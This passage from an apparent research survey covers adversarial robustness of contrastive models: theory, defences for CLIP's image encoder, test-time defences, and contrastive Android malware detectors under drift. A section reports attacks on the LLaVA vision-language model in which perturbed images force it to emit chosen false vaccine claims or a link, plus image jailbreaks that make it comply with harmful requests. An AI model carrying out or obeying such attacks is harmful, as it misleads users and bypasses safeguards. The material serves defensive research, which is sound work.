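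The theorem's sampling error shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of training examples, but for neural networks it also grows with the square of the product of the layers' weight norms. If an 18-layer network had a norm of 2 in every layer, that factor would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, and no dataset could be large enough to offset it. The theorem therefore explains why robustness can carry over, but it gives no useful number for a network like those in the tables.

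Like Alvandi and Rezaei's, the proof also requires each positive pair to be two independent images of the same class, drawn from the data the classifier will be used on, rather than two crops of one image. DynACL's results suggest that this difference matters, because much of ACL's robustness on crops did not carry over to whole images.

Based on the theory, Zou and Liu suggested penalising large weights and comparing each anchor with the average of several positives and negatives. Both changes helped somewhat on CIFAR-10. For example, the weight penalty raised accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) from 46.7% to 48.2%. They used a three-layer network and no attack stronger than PGD.

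### Does resistance to attack cost accuracy under natural shift?

Making a model robust to small input changes can make it rely more on misleading clues such as backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can shift the model's output by up to ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With an ℓ∞ limit, the maximum shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

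Suppose the object and the background always carry the same signal in training, so any two weights on them that add up to 1 predict equally well. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can shift the output by ε if all the weight is on the object, but by only 0.71ε if the weight is split equally, so adversarial training favours using the background too. With an ℓ∞ limit, the shift is ε either way, and the background offers no advantage. But if the background signal is three times as large as the object's, a weight of 1/3 on the background gives the same output as a weight of 1 on the object, and relying on the background alone cuts the shift to ε/3.

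Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with ℓ2 attacks and half with ℓ∞ attacks. All were less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered images. This gap widened on ObjectNet, which breaks the link between object and background, but not on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave that link intact.

Tests with swapped backgrounds support the same conclusion, but the results are consistent only for ℓ2 training. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own. On Waterbirds, the gap between common and rare groups widened for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models.

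None of these models was contrastive. RoCL, ACL, AdvCL and DynACL all train with ℓ∞ attacks, and the evidence that such training does harm is mixed. The little evidence on ACL concerns corruptions, where one would not expect a problem. Jiang and colleagues found that, after adversarial fine-tuning, ACL was on average 2.4 points more accurate than Selfie across 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when small changes to the training data should help or harm. They studied a linear classifier with one real and one misleading feature, and varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the label and how easily each feature separated the classes. They trained a classifier on clean data, altered the data to fool it, trained a second classifier on the altered data, and tested both on data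 where the misleading feature was useless.

ℓ2-bounded perturbations generally made the second classifier worse. ℓ∞-bounded perturbations improved it when the misleading feature agreed with the label only moderately often, or when the agreement was very strong but the real feature was easier to learn. When the agreement was strong and the misleading feature was easier to learn, both kinds of perturbation made the classifier worse. Standard adversarial training showed the same pattern.

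The harmful case resembles Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show a bird against its expected background, and backgrounds are probably easier to recognise than types of bird. This would fit the wider gaps that Moayeri and colleagues measured on Waterbirds, but the 2026 experiments used only synthetic data with two features. It is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real photographs, so researchers cannot yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm on a given dataset.

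## Can CLIP be made resistant to adversarial images?

Adversarial training makes CLIP's image encoder much harder to fool. But the usual form, a short period of fine-tuning, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and removes much of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. The contrastive loss is not essential, since a method without it does about as well on new datasets. Papers on defences that act only at test time report larger gains, but mostly against attackers who do not know about the defence.

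### Accurate on new images, helpless under attack

CLIP's robustness to natural shifts does not protect it against adversarial changes to an image. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models on 1,000 images from each of several datasets, using two gradient attacks from AutoAttack. On ordinary images, the model scored 76.6% on ImageNet, 70.9% on ImageNetV2, 71.7% on ObjectNet and 89.1% on ImageNet-R. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 0% on all four.

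Much smaller changes are enough to fool CLIP. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a smaller CLIP model with pixel changes of at most 1/255. Its average accuracy on 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 3.1% under PGD and to 0.05% under AutoAttack. CLIP's training images include many kinds of photographs and drawings, but probably almost none with noise designed to fool it.

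### Written words that mislead CLIP

An attacker can also fool CLIP without computing anything, by putting a misleading word in the picture. *Dyslexify* (2025), which proposes a defence, calls this a typographic attack and traces the weakness to CLIP's training on text. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the image, such as the title on a book cover, so an encoder that responds to writing can match images to captions more easily.

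Suppose a photograph of an apple has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 with "a photo of a clock". With its typical temperature of 0.01, CLIP rates "apple" exp(0.07/0.01), or about 1,100, times as probable as "clock". If someone sticks a note reading "clock" on the apple and the similarities change to 0.25 and 0.28, CLIP rates "clock" about 20 times as probable as "apple".

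Researchers test CLIP's resistance to typographic attacks with photographs of everyday objects and sticky notes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses two such sets, with 171 and 110 images, and a mixed set of 1,000 real and synthetic attacks. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tried 579 one-word ImageNet labels as attack text on an open version of CLIP and found that some words worked better than others.

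A sticky note completely changes a small area of the image, far exceeding a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, so training against attacks within that limit may not help. *Dyslexify* and the 2026 paper instead suppress the parts of the encoder that respond to writing. That might make CLIP worse at tasks where the writing matters, such as recognising a shop from its sign. Tests on fixed sets of sticky-note photographs don't measure how well a defence would work against someone who chose the wording and lettering to get past it.

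### Two ways to fine-tune the image encoder

The two main defenses against small pixel changes both fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images and leave its text encoder unchanged. They train the attacked image's embedding toward different targets.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. TeCoA applies adversarial training to ImageNet images, using this loss:

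TeCoA loss = −log [ exp(s_y/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here sₖ is the cosine similarity between the attacked image's embedding and the embedding of class k's name, y is the correct class, and τ is the temperature. The loss has a contrastive form, with the correct name as the positive and the other 999 names as negatives. It is also ordinary cross-entropy with a fixed classification layer made of embedded class names. Unlike CLIP's original loss, it never compares one image with another.

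Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with TeCoA. It fits the encoder to ImageNet's class names, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. And because cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, training can change that length freely, which harms other models that rely on it. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels, text or negative pairs:

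FARE loss = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

Here x is the clean image, z is the attacked version, f is the encoder being fine-tuned and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. Training moves f's embedding of each attacked image towards f₀'s embedding of the clean image. The encoder cannot reach a low loss by giving every image the same embedding, because f₀'s embeddings differ between images.

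Schlarmann and colleagues proved that staying close to the original embedding preserves CLIP's zero-shot predictions. If an image's new embedding is a distance d from the original, which has length r, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/r. With r = 10 and d = 0.5, the change is at most 0.1, so a caption that originally led by more than 0.2 would still win. The same bound holds when the new embedding comes from an attacked image, so a low FARE loss protects predictions even for classes not named in training.

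### Accuracy on ImageNet and on new datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with both methods on ImageNet for two passes through the data, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They tested them on ImageNet and 13 other datasets with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. Neither method adds a separate defence at test time, so these attacks target the whole classifier. In the table, the number after each method is the perturbation limit used in training.

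| Encoder | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, ordinary | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
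| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more ordinary accuracy at either training limit, but both methods still reduce it a lot. On car photographs, for example, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

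FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 on the other datasets is an artefact of one of them, PCAM, which has only two classes. All the encoders score close to 50% on PCAM's ordinary images, and FARE still scores 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy on unattacked images. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 61.1% on the other datasets, and TeCoA trained at 2/255 scores 60.0%. Between these two models, FARE leads by about two points under attack at 2/255 and five points at 4/255. Leaving out PCAM reduces the lead at 4/255 to three points.

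Xing and colleagues got a less favourable result for FARE with a smaller CLIP model. Training and testing at 1/255, they measured an accuracy of 21.0% for FARE and 32.2% for TeCoA under AutoAttack, averaged over 14 datasets. FARE had higher ordinary accuracy, 59.5% to 51.4%. Their training attack took two steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues' took ten. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that such settings also affect how well TeCoA works. So FARE doesn't always match TeCoA under attack, but it consistently preserves more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy.

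### Does the contrastive loss matter?

Keeping some link to CLIP's original embedding space clearly matters. *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) lists, in a public challenge, 38.2% robust accuracy for TeCoA and 10.6% for standard adversarial training. Standard adversarial training also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 64.6% to 18.5%, while TeCoA cut it to 56.0%. If the image embeddings move without regard to the text embeddings, CLIP can no longer match the two. TeCoA prevents this by using class names and FARE by using the original image embeddings, so the link does not have to be contrastive.

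Xing and colleagues tested the loss more directly by replacing TeCoA's loss with CLIP's original one while keeping ImageNet's images and labels. They then tried captions instead of labels, using one set that a language model wrote for the ImageNet images and another that came with a million web images. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets.

| Loss during fine-tuning | Training images and text | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
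|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ImageNet, labels | 32.2% |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | ImageNet, labels | 31.2% |
| TeCoA with two penalties | ImageNet, labels | 33.9% |
| CLIP's contrastive loss with two penalties | ImageNet, generated captions | 36.9% |
| CLIP's contrastive loss with two penalties | Web images and captions | 37.7% |

The penalties discourage changes in the encoder's embeddings and predictions. CLIP's loss did slightly worse than TeCoA's when trained with labels, but when trained with captions for the same images, it did three points better than TeCoA with the same penalties. The gain therefore seems to come from the richer text, although training on captions requires a loss that can handle them, which TeCoA's can't because it needs a fixed list of classes. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' theory that a contrastive loss helps only when captions are detailed. FARE could also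 use web images, since it needs no text, but Xing and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet.

The penalty on predictions comes from PMG-AFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They report an average gain of 5.0 points in robust accuracy over the best earlier method. Xing and colleagues found that PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 1.7 points under AutoAttack.

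TGA-ZSR, another TeCoA variant, adds a penalty based on which parts of the image match the text. Its measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD, higher than for either TeCoA or PMG-AFT, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

None of these encoders holds up well against perturbations larger than its training limit. The accuracy of the best one in the table, with web captions, fell from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

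### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet also removes much of the natural robustness that made CLIP attractive. Wang, Xie and colleagues blame the narrow range of ImageNet's images, so they instead trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start. They trained it with CLIP's contrastive loss and an extra loss for writing captions. They used the web dataset DataComp-1B, with equal numbers of original and generated captions.

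The table compares it with two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, both trained at 4/255. These started from a CLIP model that takes smaller images than the original CLIP model in the first row. That starting model scores 75.5% on ImageNet and 68.9% on ObjectNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet-A, 4/255 | ObjectNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
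| TeCoA | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 35.4% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 21.6% | 42.9% |

TeCoA drops less than a point on ImageNet but 29 points on ObjectNet, so it loses effective robustness as well as accuracy. ΔCLIP keeps far more effective robustness. It loses about two points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and eight on ObjectNet, and it beats the original CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It does badly on EuroSAT's satellite images, though, with 37.8% accuracy ordinarily and 5.0% under attack.

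These figures are more trustworthy than most of those for test-time defences because the attacks targeted the complete model, as they did for TeCoA and FARE. The figures do not show that the contrastive loss caused the gain, because ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different data, and Wang, Xie and colleagues did not train a comparable model with another loss. Training processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

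### Defences that act at test time

Test-time defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged, which avoids the computation needed to retrain it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which alter an incoming image again to push its embedding away from where the attacker left it. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image and combines CLIP's predictions on many augmented copies.

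The usual test is much easier to pass than the one for fine-tuned encoders. Researchers attack undefended CLIP, then test the defence on the altered images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) argues that this is realistic because an attacker may have the public model without knowing what a particular user has added. That is plausible for images spread widely online, but an attacker who studies one system could learn or guess its defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

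*FPT-Noise* (2025) uses the easier procedure to test a defence that adds image-dependent noise. The defence raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 by 52.4 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 points. Because the attacker was unaware of the noise, this is weak evidence that the defence would work against a determined adversary.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports an even larger gain, but its results also contain a clear sign that something is wrong with the attack. The method makes five copies of an image by flipping and rotating it, then compares their embeddings with the original's. If the differences all point in nearly the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the embedding along that direction by seven times the average difference. Across 13 datasets, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for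 TTC.

ATAC's accuracy on ordinary images averages 60.2%, about two points below CLIP's. On CIFAR-100, it is 52.7% on ordinary images and 86.3% on attacked ones. The second figure can't be its true robust accuracy, which can never exceed ordinary accuracy because an attacker may always leave an image unchanged. PGD uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the altered image can contain information about that label, which ATAC seems to use. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in such attacks, and report that it still beats earlier methods when they limit or remove the flaw. They also tested attacks adapted to ATAC and call its robustness against them "nontrivial".

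Test-time defences vary widely in speed and in how they affect accuracy on ordinary images. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight of them on ImageNet, where CLIP's accuracy without a defence was 68.1%. TTC reduced it to 54.7%, while R-TPT raised it to 71.2%, probably because combining answers from several copies of an image also helps when the image hasn't been attacked. But in Su and Balogh's tests, R-TPT took 916 seconds to process 1,000 images, while TTC and ATAC each took about 20 and undefended CLIP took 4.

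Test-time defences also have to decide how strongly to correct an image without knowing how strong the attack was. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences get much worse as attacks get stronger, and proposes one that adjusts its correction to each image.

### Language models that use CLIP's encoder

Many language models that accept images use CLIP to encode them, so *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* (Mao and Yang, 2023) calls CLIP a single point of failure. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They chose six target sentences, including false claims about vaccines and a link to a website, and altered 25 images for each to make LLaVA produce it. When they changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, LLaVA produced the exact sentence every time.

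Replacing a vision-language model's CLIP encoder with a TeCoA or FARE version trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 stopped every attack, even those of size 4/255, without retraining the language model. The attacks optimized each image against the whole model for 10,000 steps. This was a stronger test than attacks of 500 steps, which succeeded much less often even against the original CLIP.

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared these encoders with ΔCLIP and also trained LLaVA itself on attacked images. For captions, the table reports CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

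| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, ordinary | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, ordinary | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

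ΔCLIP protects LLaVA against adversarial images and only slightly reduces its ordinary performance. The additional training helps mainly against perturbations of 8/255 and lowers ordinary scores. This training also depends on a robust encoder, since the same kind of training with the original CLIP produced a model that did not work at all.

Robust encoders also reduce jailbreaks, in which an altered image makes the model comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original CLIP encoder, 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. The TeCoA and FARE figures are about the same as with an unaltered image, but both rose to 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that stronger attacks might succeed more often.

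At larger limits, attacks on the most robust models start to resemble typographic ones. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence at a limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with FARE but only 3.3% of the time with ΔCLIP and the additional training. The altered images for the ΔCLIP models sometimes contained visible fragments of the target sentence, although the attack only adjusted pixels to change the model's output. They suggest that training on images with misleading text might make these models even more robust.

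## Does contrastive learning keep malware detectors accurate as malware changes?

Contrastive learning can help a malware detector stay accurate as malware changes, but only if analysts keep labelling new apps. The benefit also varies widely between datasets. One contrastive detector beat an ordinary network by 15 to 21 points on one collection of Android apps but had no consistent lead on three others. In the clearest test, which removed only the contrastive loss, performance fell by less than a point.

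### Why malware detectors age

Many Android malware detectors examine an app without running it. They often use the features of an earlier detector called Drebin, such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if not, so an app becomes a list of thousands of ones and zeros. A classifier learns which combinations indicate malware.

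Those combinations change over time as malware authors add functions, disguise old ones and write new kinds of malware, and as developers update harmless apps. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of malware that keeps stealing data but switches from sending it by text message to using an encrypted web connection, which changes its features.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, a different group from the one behind SimCLR, measured how quickly this matters. They trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of use. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms in one number:

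F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, FP the number of harmless apps it flags, and FN the number of malicious apps it misses. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, or 100%. Accuracy would be misleading because about 90% of the apps in most of these tests are harmless, so a detector that labeled every app harmless would be about 90% accurate but have an F1 of 0. If 1,000 of 10,000 apps are malicious, and a detector misses 140 of them and flags 77 harmless apps, its F1 is 1,720/1,937, or 89%.

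The usual remedy is active learning. Each month the detector picks some new apps, analysts label them, and the detector trains on them. Labels are scarce because an analyst can review only about 80 apps a day. The standard way to pick apps is uncertainty sampling, which selects those whose predicted probability of being malicious is closest to 50%.

### Finding apps unlike any known family

CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses contrastive learning to find apps that don't resemble the training data. Two apps from the same malware family form a positive pair, and two from different families form a negative pair. Harmless apps count as one more family. CADE's encoder is part of an autoencoder, so its output has to keep enough information to reconstruct each app's features.

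CADE then compares a new app's embedding z with every known group:

score = minimum over groups of | ‖z − μ‖ − d | / MAD

Here μ is the group's centre, d is the median distance of its training apps from that centre, and MAD measures how much those distances typically vary. If d is 2 and MAD is 0.5, a new app at distance 4 scores 4, and one at distance 2.1 scores 0.2. If an app's lowest score across the groups is high, it fits none of them, so an analyst should look at it.

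Chen and colleagues found that this works poorly when most apps are harmless, as they are in practice. They trained a CADE-style encoder on harmless apps and two malware families, then tested it on a third family, admogo. The encoder placed about half of the admogo apps in or near the harmless region. Part of the reason is that CADE's training pairs treat two malware families as no more alike than malware and a harmless app, so training does little to teach the encoder what different kinds of malware have in common.

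### Three degrees of similarity

Chen and colleagues designed their hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) to fix this. It sorts pairs of apps into three kinds and penalises each according to the distance D between the two embeddings:

| Pair | Aim | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two malicious apps from the same family | As close as possible | D |
| Two malicious apps from different families, or two harmless apps | At most m apart | max(0, D − m) |
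| One malicious app and one harmless app | At least 2m apart | max(0, 2m − D) |

The margin m is a fixed distance that the experimenter sets. For each app, HCC averages the penalties within each kind of pair and adds the three averages. Suppose m is 1, and a malicious app is 0.3 from another member of its family, 1.4 from malware of a different family and 1.2 from a harmless app. The penalties are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5.

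A small classification network takes the embedding and predicts whether the app is malicious. HCC trains this network and the encoder together by adding a cross-entropy loss to the contrastive loss, weighted so that neither dominates.

The two margins leave some room for drift. If every known malicious app is at least 2m from every harmless one, a new malicious app that lands within m of a known malicious app is still at least m from every harmless app. But the loss can't guarantee that new malware will land that close. Chen and colleagues cite the image comparison in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* as support for expecting robustness, although HCC gets its pairs from labels rather than augmentations.

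### Choosing apps for analysts to label

HCC's other new part is the pseudo-loss, a score for choosing which apps analysts should label. It treats HCC's own prediction for an app as the true label and measures how well that label fits the known apps nearby:

1. Predict whether the new app is malicious or harmless.
2. Find the 1,023 labelled apps with the nearest embeddings.
3. Average max(0, D − m) over the neighbours with the predicted label, average max(0, 2m − D) over the neighbours with the other label, and add the two averages.
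4. Add the weighted cross-entropy loss for the predicted label, which is largest when the predicted probability is near 50%.

Suppose m is 1. An app gets 0 in step 3 if HCC calls it malicious and its neighbours are all malicious and 0.4 away. An app from a new family might fall between the malicious and harmless clusters. If HCC calls it malicious, and its malicious neighbours are 1.2 away and its harmless ones 1.1 away, it gets 0.2 for the malicious neighbours and 0.9 for the harmless ones, a total of 1.1. Analysts label the apps with the highest totals.

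### Results on apps from 2013 to 2021

Chen and colleagues tested HCC on two datasets, APIGraph (about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018) and AndroZoo (about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021). They trained on the first year of each, chose settings using the next six months, and tested on each later month in turn. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, instead of from human analysts.

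With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the best earlier method, a linear support vector machine with uncertainty sampling, missed 14.1% of malware and flagged 0.86% of harmless apps. HCC missed 9.4% and flagged 0.48%, which raised F1 from 88.5% to 92.7%. A classifier that never got new labels missed an average of 38% of malware. With 50 labels a month, HCC reached an F1 of 89.2%, about the same as an ordinary network with 400.

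The gain was larger on AndroZoo, where HCC raised F1 from 70.2% to 80.5% with 200 labels a month but still missed 28% of malware.

One episode suggests HCC's advantage depends partly on which apps it selects for labelling. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor spread through the APIGraph data. Even with its contrastive encoder, HCC missed every Mecor app, as did the SVM. HCC's F1 fell to 83% and the SVM's to 79%. HCC then selected some Mecor apps for labelling, and its F1 was back at 94% in July. The SVM selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

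### Separating the loss from the rest of HCC

HCC differs from earlier detectors in its loss, its selection rule and its monthly training. Most earlier work retrained the detector from scratch every month, whereas HCC continues from the previous month's weights. The detector therefore already fits the old apps well, so the newly labeled apps have the largest losses and the most influence, even though they are typically less than 1% of the training set.

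Chen and colleagues' results with 200 labels a month on APIGraph partly separate these changes:

| Detector | Monthly training | Selection rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | From scratch | Uncertainty | 87.0% |
| Ordinary network | Continued | Uncertainty | 88.5% |
| HCC | Continued | Uncertainty | 91.5% |
| Contrastive, without the hierarchy | Continued | Pseudo-loss | 91.6% |
| HCC | Continued | Pseudo-loss | 92.7% |

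Continuing the training added about 1.5 points. Replacing the ordinary network with HCC's added three more, and the pseudo-loss added about one. The hierarchy also contributed about one point, judging by the last two rows.

Some of the three-point gain could come from HCC's larger network rather than its contrastive loss. HCC puts a four-layer encoder in front of a classification network that is already the same size as the whole ordinary network, and Chen and colleagues did not train this larger network without the contrastive loss.

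They also compared two SVMs, one using an app's original features and the other using embeddings from an encoder trained with the hierarchical contrastive loss. Both used the same selection rule and trained from scratch each month. With 200 labels, the embeddings raised F1 from 88.2% to 90.2% on APIGraph and from 69.9% to 80.3% on AndroZoo. With 50 labels on APIGraph, they lowered F1 from 87.6% to 86.0%. The encoder therefore learned useful features, especially on AndroZoo, but an equally large encoder trained with cross-entropy might have learned them too.

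### A stronger ordinary network, and newer apps

HCC's advantage looks much less general in later tests. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) introduced AURORA, a framework for testing malware detectors as apps change. Its October 2026 revision compared HCC with an ordinary network on four datasets. The table shows average F1 for different numbers of labels per month.

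| Dataset and test period | Detector | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | Ordinary network | 29.9% | 32.9% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | HCC | 27.9% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | Ordinary network | 54.2% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | HCC | 75.1% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | Ordinary network | 89.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
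| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | HCC | 88.6% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | Ordinary network | 82.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | HCC | 82.7% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 88.3% |

On APIGraph, the ordinary network beat HCC with every number of labels. With 200 labels it scored 92.2%, while Chen and colleagues' version scored 87.0% on nearly the same months. Both networks started from scratch each month, but the newer one is wider and uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. The improvement of about five points is larger than HCC's original lead over the SVM, and HCC's original score of 92.7% is only half a point higher than the newer network's. Much of HCC's reported gain on APIGraph may therefore reflect weak competitors.

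HCC's fall to 85.7% with 400 labels is odd, since Chen and colleagues measured 93.5% in the same setting. But with fewer labels, the ordinary network also scored higher than HCC, so the result of the comparison does not depend on that figure.

Small changes to a model's settings can matter as much as the choice of loss function. Chen and colleagues simplified their SVM by changing one setting. This lowered its F1 on the training year from 96.3% to 95.8%, but raised its F1 over the following six months, with active learning, from 87.9% to 90.0%.

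The exception is AndroZoo, where HCC beats the ordinary network by 15 to 21 points. HCC continued its training each month while the ordinary network was retrained from scratch, but that probably explains little of the gap. When Chen and colleagues let their ordinary network continue training on AndroZoo, its F1 changed by between −1.2 and +3.3 points. Contrastive embeddings also gave a large gain on AndroZoo in the SVM comparison. The AndroZoo results are the best evidence that HCC's encoder can help under drift, though network size remains a possible cause of the gains.

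Hypercube, AURORA's main dataset, has about 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024. Herzog and colleagues trained ten detectors on the 2021 apps. Most of them, including HCC and the ordinary network, used uncertainty sampling to choose new apps to label. HCC and the ordinary network were both updated on their 5,000 most recent labels. With 400 labels a month, HCC scored 39.1% and the ordinary network 38.5%. With 50 or 100 labels a month, the ordinary network scored two to three points higher than HCC.

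Two other detectors with contrastive training, CADE and TIF, each scored 38.3% with 400 labels. DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, scored highest at 43.5%. None of the detectors stayed accurate, and each lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on average.

The Hypercube test used an adapted version of HCC. This version had labels for malicious and harmless apps but not for malware families, so it had no same-family pairs and therefore no hierarchy. It also chose apps by uncertainty instead of the pseudo-loss. In Chen and colleagues' tests on APIGraph, the hierarchy and the pseudo-loss each added about one point, so the original might do somewhat better on Hypercube. The result is still evidence about the contrastive loss, because a simpler version of that loss brought almost no gain when the selection rule was the same.

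### Why CADE and HCC miss their own errors

A detector can use its uncertainty score to pass doubtful cases to a person as well as to choose apps for training. To pass on the right cases, its errors need higher uncertainty scores than its correct predictions. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Hypercube, with 400 labels a month. They calculated the share of each month's errors that were among the 400 most uncertain apps, and estimated the probability that a randomly chosen error had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

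| Detector | Uncertainty score | Errors among the 400 most uncertain | Probability, first six months | Probability, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Predicted probability | 30.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| HCC | Predicted probability | 27.4% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 17.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE | Predicted probability | 21.4% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| CADE | Distance | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

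The special scores of CADE and HCC found only slightly more errors than random choice, which would find 11.7% of them and give a probability of 0.5. Both scores found fewer errors than the same detector's predicted probability did. By the last six months, the pseudo-loss ranked errors slightly worse than chance.

CADE's score relies on errors lying far from every known group, but on Hypercube many errors lay at distances typical of a known group. A malicious app that shares most of its features with harmless apps can land in the middle of the harmless cluster. The detector then classifies it as harmless, and the distance score marks it as familiar. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's score marked as most familiar, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% overall. The formula also gives a high score to an app unusually close to a group's centre. In the earlier example, an app at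 distance 0.5 would score 3, though it might be easy to classify.

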